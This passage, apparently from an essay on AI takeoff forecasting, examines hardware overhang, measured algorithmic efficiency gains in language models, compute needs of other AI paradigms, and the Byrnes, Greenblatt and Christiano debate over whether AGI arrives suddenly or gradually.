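Optical cables are a better comparison for a late algorithm, though Heninger set them aside because no outside event had caused their pause. Their capacity grew through successive designs, most of which needed one important change. The fourth generation needed three at once. It came later than expected from the trend, and capacity then grew unusually fast until it was back on the trend. An AI algorithm whose parts are useless separately could also arrive after a long stall and bring a leap. The graph doesn't show whether some unused resource had built up during the stall, as computing power would in a hardware overhang. Particle accelerators also had slow periods when existing designs were reaching their limits, and new designs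 then brought faster growth.

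## Paradigms in which compute sets the pace of progress

Spare hardware accumulates when computing power grows before anyone has found the algorithm that could use it. In a hardware-limited paradigm, the algorithm is known before there is enough computing power to exploit it, so each new level of ability first appears in a system that costs about as much as anyone can afford.

Compute has set the pace of progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, for most of its history. Deep learning is also where researchers have tried hardest to separate the effect of new ideas from that of more compute.

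### Small steps at the limit of the budget

Suppose each noticeable step in ability takes ten times as much training compute as the last. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, so a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. If software didn't change, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach each step about a year and a half after the leader. Jumping two steps at once would take a hundred times the compute.

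The paradigm determines whether the first system at each step also takes a lot of compute to run. A brain emulation does, however its builders obtain it. But the cluster that trained a language model can run many copies of it, and the number of copies grows at each step because training compute grows faster than the compute each copy needs.

Training is therefore the expensive, rare step in deep learning. Many copies of each new model can run from its first day, which meets the definition of a hardware overhang if the model is powerful enough. But many copies of slightly weaker models were already running the day before, so the change is small.

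### Neural networks before graphics chips

Some of the ideas that had to wait for graphics chips were decades old. Backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's internal numbers, became popular in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had a network that read handwritten digits. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network for sequences such as text.

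In 2012 AlexNet combined old ideas with a few newer ones at a much larger scale. Training it took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which two gaming graphics cards completed in under a week. A 1989 workstation performing a few million operations per second would have taken thousands of years.

Better software would have helped in 1989 too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* mentions an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's digit reader at its original size, trained it with modern methods, and cut its errors by 60%. Some of those methods could presumably have run on the old machines. But reading digits is a much easier task than AlexNet's, and better training methods would not have made up for the thousands of years those machines would have needed to train AlexNet.

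Neural networks had a modest hardware overhang in 2012 because gamers had already been buying graphics cards for years. Developers used it up gradually, moving from two gaming cards to clusters of tens of thousands of data-centre chips over more than a decade, because each larger run needed more money, new engineering and some evidence that it would be worth the cost.

### Testing improvements one at a time

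Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much algorithmic improvements had contributed to language models' progress. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which a model's errors fall with larger size, more training data and a later publication year. From the effect of publication year, they derived the figure Byrnes questioned, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, this amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while training compute grew about a millionfold.

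The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, since no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000 times. The formula also rests on the assumption that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, went looking for the individual improvements behind that number. They used ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. Their starting point was a small modern Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. It had 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, trained the network again at several learning rates, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. (Loss measures how badly a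 model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute saved by the modern one |
|---|---|---:|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44 times |
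| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 times |

The gains were smaller still in combination. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once to make a "Retro Transformer", the separate results implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. They compared reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Components designed to work together perform badly when one is out of date, so testing them separately exaggerates each one's contribution.

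Switching from an LSTM to the modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, still left the total below a factor of 100, so most of the 22,000-fold saving remained unexplained.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported a similar result from a network about 45 times larger. Together, three improvements that work at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. He contrasted them with improvements such as the Transformer, for which published estimates of the reduction in large models are a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

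### An advantage that grows with compute

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier tokens, while a Transformer can directly access any earlier token in its context. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at eight sizes and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as compute increased.

A small difference of this kind has large effects. Take away the part of the loss that no model can remove, and let the rest be a × C^(−α) for the LSTM and b × C^(−β) for the Transformer, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with C, the LSTM needs (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α). The compute-equivalent gain is that amount divided by C:

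gain = constant × C^(β/α − 1)

The Transformer saves the same proportion of compute at every scale if α and β are equal, but if β is larger, the gain grows with scale, making the Transformer a scale-dependent algorithm. In the paper's first version, the gain was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. It roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to a β about a third larger than α.

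Gundlach and colleagues revised the paper in November 2026, and some widely quoted numbers changed:

| Gain over an LSTM | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Modern Transformer, smallest scale | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
| Modern Transformer, near the top of the tested range | 26–28 times | 29 times |
| Transformer at the compute of 2017, extrapolated | 91 times | 77 times |
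| All improvements, 2012–2023 | 6,930 times | 3,360 times |

In the revised paper, the small-scale results hardly changed, but the total for 2012–2023 fell by half. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still has the older total. The revised paper also gives a range of 485 to 35,860 times, depending on the assumptions, which includes Ho's 22,000.

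Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) used figures from the first version of a paper on algorithmic progress to estimate how algorithms would have improved if training compute had not grown. Along the largest training runs from 2017 to 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. If every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Both estimates are rough, since the revised paper drops the 21,400 figure and another passage in the first version put the gain at 10^18 FLOP at only 20-fold. But the gap is so large that much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas was probably a few ideas whose benefits increased as training runs grew.

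One calculation in the first version uses a hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers, all built the same way. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs of matching ability, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Since nobody invents anything during the series, the 63% comes entirely from buying more compute.

The second large contribution was a change in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised using most of any increase in compute for bigger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that size and training text should grow about equally. The two methods nearly agree at the scales Kaplan's team tested and diverge at larger ones, so the correction helped little in small runs. In the first version, it was equivalent to multiplying compute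 by 3.7 at the scale of 2023 and by nearly ten at that of 2025.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the mixture-of-experts design reduced the compute needed by at most a factor of two at any scale, because the controlled comparisons they found were small or noisy.

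*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain that grows with compute. The researchers trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and predicted that a well-designed mixture would reduce the compute needed more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. To check, they trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture that used only 0.85 billion for each token on the same trillion tokens. The mixture did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. Forethought cites another study that estimated a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP.

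The theory is less settled. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling formula and leaves the exponent unchanged. The gain would then be the same for training runs of any size.

Mixture-of-experts models could increase the number of AI copies that existing hardware can run, because they save compute in running as well as in training. Tian's mixture does about a seventh as many operations per token as the dense model, so the same chips could run up to seven times as many copies. But storing its 17.5 billion total parameters takes almost three times as much memory.

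### Small experiments and better data

The main weakness of the Transformer result is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the extrapolation goes to 10^23, as Epoch AI pointed out. A slight error in either exponent becomes a very large error over a millionfold increase in compute. Ho's data can't settle the matter, because formulas with changing exponents predicted the results almost as well as the one his team chose. Later estimates often keep the older assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does so in its main calculation and leaves the effect of scale for future work.

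The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because Transformers have had years of tuning at large scale and LSTMs very little. In one test, Gundlach and colleagues cut their LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by switching off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change how fast it grows. They also left out recent redesigns, and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds one of these competitive with Transformers. The growing gap is therefore between the Transformer and the LSTMs of the 2010s, and there seems to be more than one way to close it.

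Better training data is a rival explanation for the missing progress. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and tested the resulting models on ten question-answering benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. All the designs were Transformers, so the experiment didn't test the LSTM. But the results are consistent with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that changes to the Transformer since its invention have reduced compute needs only a little in small runs.

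Patel and his colleague thought the design changes had also mattered because they made larger amounts of compute usable. Bigger networks are prone to break down in training or run out of memory, and much of the research went into preventing this. A method that keeps a training run stable on 100,000 chips may save nothing on a run that uses eight.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the leading models. Their training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers made that compute 7.5 times more effective. But the compute needed to reach a modest level of ability fell by a factor of as much as 8,000, which seems to conflict with the finding that algorithmic improvements help small training runs least.

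Part of the answer may be that small models now learn from large ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a bigger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the bigger model. If savings of this kind explain much of the figure of 8,000, they came after somebody had trained the large models, which is the usual order in a hardware-limited paradigm.

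### Easier to notice, but larger if found late

Forethought describes two opposite ways in which scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage grows with compute, affect the case for an overhang. As compute grows, a good idea stands out more clearly from a well-tuned older method, so researchers are less likely to miss it. But if they do miss it for years, it starts with a larger advantage. An algorithm that would reduce compute needs threefold today might reduce them a hundredfold if researchers found it later.

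Forethought illustrates the first effect by imagining that nobody had invented the Transformer. A researcher who built a very bad one in 2026 might get a hundredfold improvement over the LSTM instead of a thousandfold, and would still notice. The effect also appears at much smaller scales. With the first version's figures, a first attempt that lost nine tenths of the Transformer's advantage would look worse than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, almost three times better at 10^17 and about 13 times better at 10^19. One H100 can do a run of 10^17 FLOP in about four minutes and one of 10^19 in seven hours. A student in 2026 could therefore test the idea in a day, once somebody had thought of it.

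Small experiments can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other changes help only at larger scale. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important in later models. Josephson concluded that access to large-scale compute is a major research advantage. Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

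An algorithm that works only at large scale shouldn't produce much of an overhang by itself. Researchers can't discover its value until they have enough compute to test it, and at that point its advantage over the old method is just beginning to appear. A big jump requires compute to keep growing for years past that point while nobody tries the idea.

In Forethought's example, the delay would be a little over seven years if the gain rose from 3 to 100 at 63% a year, the growth rate for Transformers against LSTMs. The largest training runs would grow by a factor of tens of thousands in that time. The Transformer's own delay, counted from when compute had made it useful, was much shorter.

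Tian and colleagues found that extra training compute is best divided about equally between a larger model and more data. If a new algorithm made training a hundred times more efficient and followed the same rule, its developer could match an existing model with one a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the text. The same chips could then run ten times as many copies, rather than a hundred times as many. More likely, the developer would use the usual amount of compute for training and get a much more capable model, so the jump would be mostly in ability.

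Forethought applies its argument to AI 2040, a proposal to raise the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. If the proposal worked, it would deliberately create an overhang. Forethought expects the slowdown to fail, because important algorithms would become more obvious as compute grew. If an algorithm's gain doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, one that stayed hidden until 2035 would bring a gain 64 times as large as it would today. The same evidence makes a cap on training runs look better, since algorithms would erode it more slowly than people had thought.

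*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some university laboratories already do. If so, past progress is weak evidence of what a long shortage of compute would produce. A shortage might even push researchers towards algorithms that need very little hardware, the kind that would lead to the largest overhang.

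### What arrives last in other paradigms

Other approaches to general AI need different things, and whichever comes last largely decides how the first system arrives.

| Paradigm | What arrives last | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Compute for the next training run | Many copies of a somewhat better model |
| Brain emulation | Compute | One costly or slow emulation, then growth at the pace of hardware |
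| Brain emulation | Scanning | Many copies of the first person scanned |
| Brain emulation | Working models of neurons | Many copies of everyone already scanned |
| Hand-built symbolic systems | Knowledge that people have to write down | Cheap copies whose abilities grow slowly |
| Self-play agents | A simulator and a way to keep score | Fast progress at one task, then many copies |
| Brain-like learning | The learning algorithm | Many copies on existing chips, once training is over |

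Brain emulation needs three things: a scan detailed enough to record how a brain's neurons connect, models of how each kind of neuron behaves, and enough compute to run the result. Compute sets the pace only if it is the last of the three to become available, though people often treat emulation as the typical hardware-limited paradigm. If an emulation at human speed takes 10^22 FLOP/s, all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported one or two. If simpler models of neurons are good enough and 10^18 FLOP/s is sufficient, the same chips could have run 16,000, leaving aside memory and the connections between chips.

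Sandberg recommended working harder on scanning and neuroscience in the hope of getting brain emulations early, while hardware was still scarce. He saw that neuroscience might delay emulation anyway, and wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* that "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too". There is some reason to expect neuroscience to lag behind hardware. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and decades later researchers were still working out how to get the worm's behaviour from it, even though simulating 302 neurons doesn't need a supercomputer.

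Animal emulations would probably provide some warning of human ones. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person, so a mouse emulation should work first. If compute were the only remaining limit and grew 2.6-fold a year, a human emulation would follow about seven years later. The wait could be much shorter if hardware were already plentiful and a human scan were already stored. If scanning were the last technology to be ready, the first emulations would all be copies of one person, with the same skills and gaps, until someone else was scanned.

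Hand-built symbolic systems need the least compute. To build the expert systems of the 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules. Such programs run on ordinary computers, so a general AI of this kind could run as an enormous number of copies at once. But if its ability came from millions of rules, the previous month's version would have been nearly as good and just as easy to copy. General AI would arrive abruptly only if the rules had already been written and a general method of reasoning with them was still missing.

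Self-play agents learn by competing against themselves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and overtook Stockfish after about four hours. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, and the finished program played on four, so the same chips could run 1,250 copies. Self-play can go from beginner to superhuman within hours, but only where a computer can quickly simulate the task and determine who won. We lack such simulators for running a company or doing biology.

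Language-model developers now use a related method, rewarding a model when a program can check that its answer is correct. Forethought thinks the method's success depends on scale, though it knows of no clean measurement of this. A model that almost never succeeds gets almost no rewards to learn from, so the method works poorly until ordinary training has made the model good enough to succeed sometimes.

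Brain-like learning algorithms are the clearest software-limited case. Byrnes estimates that running one copy takes at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed that speed in 2005. If this estimate is right, t0, the year in which hardware could first run one copy, was no later than 2005 for the owner of such a machine.

The overhang looks shorter when the compute needed for training is included. Thirty years of experience at 10^14 FLOP/s takes about 10^23 FLOP, which would have occupied a machine of that speed for the full thirty years. Training runs of that size became practical only around 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about three times as much compute. Until then, few people could have tested a complete brain-like algorithm on that much experience, even if they had known how to write one.

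## Whether a new algorithm would arrive complete or in stages

A brain-like learning algorithm would produce many AIs at once only if it were fairly efficient soon after it first worked. First versions of programs are usually inefficient. If each copy of the first version needed thousands of chips, its owners could run only a few AIs to start with, and the number would grow as programmers improved the code.

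Suppose the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range and about the speed of one H100, and somebody finds an algorithm that learns from 30 years of experience, as a person does. With the chips that were running at the end of 2025, the number of copies would depend on how the first working version compared with the brain:

| Compute needed, relative to the brain | H100s needed to train it in a month | Copies on all running AI chips | Copies on OpenAI's chips |
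|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 times as much | 1 million | 16,000 | 1,700 |
| 10 times as much | 10,000 | 1.6 million | 170,000 |
| The same | 1,000 | 16 million | 1.7 million |

If the first version of the algorithm needs 1,000 times the brain's compute, only a few companies could train it, and the world's chips could run 16,000 copies, which would be a mild overhang. If it needs no more compute than the brain, a start-up could train it for about $2 million at October 2026 rental prices, and the same chips could run 16 million copies.

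If programmers doubled the program's efficiency every year, about the fastest rate in the earlier comparison of software gains, they would take ten years to make it 1,000 times more efficient. To do it in two years, they would have to make it 32 times more efficient each year.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes expects the first impressive version to be efficient already, or to become so very quickly. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicted that language models will never reach AGI and that a different paradigm will, once somebody finds what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.)

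Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, that start with random connections and learn from experience. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and simulations based on them are only toy models. With a complete and correct theory, programmers could build a simulation that did everything the cortex does. Nobody can do this yet, so Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

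He also thinks the algorithm must be fairly compact. People have only about 25,000 genes, which must specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah.

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that the algorithm is still undiscovered. Brains can't use backpropagation in its usual form, so researchers might not recognise a familiar method in them. The reader cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. Several newer network designs also match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which the reader took as a sign that most gains come from scale. But a familiar algorithm wouldn't explain why people learn from so much less experience than language models do.

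Another objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes conceded that people rarely overlook very profitable ideas for years, but named a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He added that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and that the same could be true of a simple core of intelligence.

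### A few chips and at most two years

Byrnes guessed that the gaming graphics card he thought could run a human-level AI could also train one from scratch, but he expected researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks in practice. At full speed, those chips would do about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in two weeks, roughly 1,700 times less than the 2 × 10^25 he cited for GPT-4. That training total is also only about an eighth of what a brain-like program would use over 30 years of experience at 10^14 FLOP/s, his upper estimate for such a program. He must therefore be assuming that the AI will need less experience than a person, or less compute for each year of it.

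He expected very little work to separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He estimated 0 to 30 person-years of research, over 0 to 2 years. At the low end, a single training run would produce both within about a week. He contrasted this with *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

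Byrnes's two-year estimate starts when the new method does something that clearly points towards AGI. Because language models can already do so much, a new method would have to be very good before many people noticed it. Until then, he expects it to be as obscure as probabilistic programming, a small field with some enthusiasts and a few niche uses. Researchers might therefore spend decades improving the method before the two years begin. Its arrival would then surprise most people, even if specialists had seen steady progress.

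### Learning from scratch

Byrnes thinks most of the work comes early because of how the new AI would learn. A language model gets useful abilities quickly by imitating human text, but he doubts that imitation can take it far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. His example is the deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and created Nicaraguan Sign Language. He argues that an AI able to reach human-level understanding in this way could continue past it with more training and few new ideas.

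Byrnes's model for this is the self-taught program AlphaZero. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it much better than any human took little more. He also listed ways to improve on the brain once its algorithm was known, such as adding neurons, running it faster, making it more curious, and copying it and merging what the copies learn.

His prediction about training time matters most for the overhang. He expects researchers to make training fast while the method still looks unimportant, since nobody would run a program for a year if a few months of programming could shorten the run to weeks. By the time the AI reached human level, they would already have made the easy optimizations, so h, the compute per copy, would be low.

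Byrnes addressed the usual objection that developers will use up easy gains, such as extra speed or size, before reaching human level, to make up for whatever their program still lacks. He replied that this can't be true of every ingredient at once, since something must limit the pace. That limit would have to be a shortcoming that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and Byrnes couldn't think of one. He added that researchers who got stuck could consult 100,000 existing papers on the brain, which would become much more useful once somebody understood the basic algorithm.

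In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes considers how quickly people run out of ways to make a machine-learning method more efficient. Some researchers think there are always many improvements left, which together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks people soon get close to the limit that their data and hardware allow. He reads the history of language models as weak support for this, and expects a brain-like algorithm to improve even faster because it wouldn't depend on carefully prepared data and researchers could test changes in small runs that use little compute.

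Even on Byrnes's figures, the first version could be quite inefficient. He suggests that a hasty implementation might be 20 times slower than a well-optimised one on the same hardware, and that many months later there might still be room to make it three times more efficient. A factor of 20 would reduce the 16 million copies in the table's last row to 800,000.

Byrnes's reading of the history is also open to dispute. The first version of his analysis, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, classified methods that train a model further after it has learned from text, such as rewarding it for correct answers, as changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. A reader objected that these methods save compute too, because they let a small model match a larger one that lacks them. Byrnes also said he hadn't checked whether image recognition followed a different pattern. It seems to have,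 since the 44-fold saving after AlexNet took seven years to build up.

### Greenblatt's answer

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in a comment that inefficiency would limit the first useful version. He expected it to need perhaps 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, though it would already be better than them at some tasks. He expected developers to run this version on very large clusters and use it to automate much of AI research. More than a year would then pass before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

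Another commenter estimated a human lifetime's compute at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, so a thousand times as much would have cost $200 million. A large AI company could pay that but hardly any university could, so the first version would probably come from an organisation that already had a huge number of chips.

How much an inefficient algorithm reduces the number of copies depends on whether the inefficiency is in learning or in running. Greenblatt's figure is for learning, but in the table at the start of this section, running is assumed to be equally inefficient. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^26 FLOP on training over 100 days. If the finished AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run, the figure used here for the brain, the same cluster can then run about 35,000 copies. If running it also takes 1,000 times the brain's compute, the cluster can run only 35.

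If the first AI learns inefficiently, fewer developers will have enough computing power to train it, but those who do will have plenty of hardware to run it, as with language models. Greenblatt's argument supports expecting a small overhang only if early versions also need a lot of computing power to run.

Greenblatt also doubted that a simple core would be quick to develop. He estimated that a 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, yet people needed years of research to develop them. And developers could combine a new method with existing ones. For instance, they might train a brain-like program on 10^26 FLOP worth of the best human text and get useful results long before the new method was good enough to work alone.

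Byrnes thought such a mixture would do more harm than good. He argued that a person would probably understand less if something in her brain made her automatically repeat whatever she had heard others say in the same situation. Greenblatt replied that developers only need some way of using the data, whether or not the brain's algorithm can copy people. Language models trained on miscellaneous computer code get better at many other tasks, so imitation can teach a model more than how to repeat what it has seen.

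In the same discussion, Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In this version, a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. But he expected takeoff to last between six months and a few years, which overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 2 years. They differ more over who will build the first powerful systems and how much people will have seen beforehand.

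### Crossing the human range in Go

Both men used Go as evidence. AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's self-taught Go program of 2017. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from 2400, about the level of the world's thousandth-best player, to 4000, above the best. By hour 40 the run had used less than three times as much compute as by hour 15. Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold increase in compute moved the program up by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how widely human players differ in skill.

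In his example, a skilled player is two standard deviations above the median, better than about 98% of players, and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it. He calculated that crossing that gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute at the rate AlphaGo Zero improved with compute. For AI in general, he expected each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top experts. If that rate held across the whole gap, crossing it would take almost 40,000 times more compute.

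Greenblatt thought the curve from a single training run probably makes progress look faster than it was. The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and trained for much longer than the version in that run. He also guessed that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, moved through the range of human skill more slowly.

How long it takes to get 300 times more compute depends on the starting point. A team that had reached the level of a skilled human with ten H100s would need 3,000, which it could rent for a week for about $1.4 million. A company that had needed a million H100s to reach that level would need 300 million. Even if the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it won't equal that many H100s until about the end of 2028, so the company would have to train for much longer or wait for a better algorithm. The same result from Go fits Byrnes's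 forecast if the first version needs little compute, and Greenblatt's if it needs a lot.

Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suggests language models will first automate a lot of human work, and a new method will then overtake the best people within a year or two. The new method would use vast amounts of compute, as AlphaZero did with the 5,000 chips it needed, rather than come from a small team with a few chips.

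### Christiano's argument for continuity

Greenblatt built on an older argument. The economist Robin Hanson defended a gradual takeoff in 2008, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano later became its leading advocate. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that even this will transform the world. An AI that can't yet double the economy in a year might still make it grow by 50%.

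Christiano proposed a test for whether general AI arrives gradually. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At today's growth rates a doubling takes more than 20 years, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth. AI that improves gradually starts to change the economy earlier, which is why one heading in his essay, quoted in a 2021 discussion between him and Yudkowsky, is "Slower takeoff means faster progress".

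Progress in Go fits this view poorly. In another 2021 discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky considered how far DeepMind had departed from the earlier trend, in which Go programs gained about 200 rating points a year. By DeepMind's ratings, its best self-taught program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain took five years and would have taken 16 at the earlier rate. Some of it came from using more hardware during play, and ratings from games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate improvement. Christiano's best guess, allowing for both, was that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

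He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously spent on Go. Even the AlphaGo prototype involved much more engineering than any earlier attempt. In his view, new inventions usually start small, and by the time they matter to the economy, an industry has formed around them and progress has become more predictable. He conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI rose the way AlphaZero's play did, takeoff would be extremely fast.

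The most abrupt arrival he thought plausible was one like that of nuclear weapons, and even the atomic bomb took years, tens of billions of dollars and a country responsible for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. A neglected algorithm that needs only ten chips looks more like Go before AlphaGo, whereas an algorithm that needs a million chips would already be part of an industry.

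Yudkowsky doubted that a nearly finished AI would be nearly as useful as a finished one. He said that someone with 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism wouldn't get even 10% of the organism's effects. Similarly, he considered driverless cars that can handle 99% of situations almost worthless economically. Christiano thought the AI of the time had few uses mainly because it was still stupid, and less because of gaps in its abilities. If Yudkowsky is right, hardly anyone will pay for early versions of a new algorithm, and improvements that specialists can see may have almost no effect on the economy until the last gap closes.

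### What evolution suggests

Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued from evolution that useful partial versions must exist. Evolution works by small changes, and a change usually has to help an animal to spread, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers should be able to benefit from some of them before they have them all. The reader admitted that one innovation might still account for most of the value.

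The reply was that researchers may not find the parts in the order in which they evolved. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of simpler machines, each of which worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Rats might already have all the important parts. If so, evolution still had to supply a larger brain with blood and keep it from developing cancer, while a programmer could enlarge a program by changing one number and buying more chips.

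Byrnes accepted that incomplete versions would exist, but didn't expect them to impress anyone, because a new AI has to do something that language models can't, while an animal's brain only has to help the animal survive. An AI as intelligent as a rat would be a remarkable scientific result but would have few customers. Developers might not gain much from adding individual parts of the algorithm to language models either. Byrnes thought developers already knew about the useful parts outside the cortex, such as ways of learning from rewards.

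The reader wasn't convinced that the cortex contains only one important idea. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, but the genome has ample room for 20. If the cortex depends on that many, researchers who had found the first few might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could take years, which answers Byrnes's question about what would limit the pace.

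Evolution can also be used to argue for a sudden change. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically very similar, yet only humans build computers, so perhaps one small difference matters enormously. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano gives this argument some weight but thinks it leaves out optimisation for performance. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, while AI developers aim directly at useful abilities. Developers would therefore have more reason to find and use a small improvement in reasoning as soon as it was available, but they could do so only if they were working on the right kind of algorithm.

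### What large developers would do with a new idea

Large developers might start using the algorithm very quickly, whoever finds it. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argued against the view that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is T / (T + t).

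The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years. These are rough guesses based on one date each, and an advance of either size might not be enough for AGI. Byrnes's guess in 2025 was 5 to 25 years.

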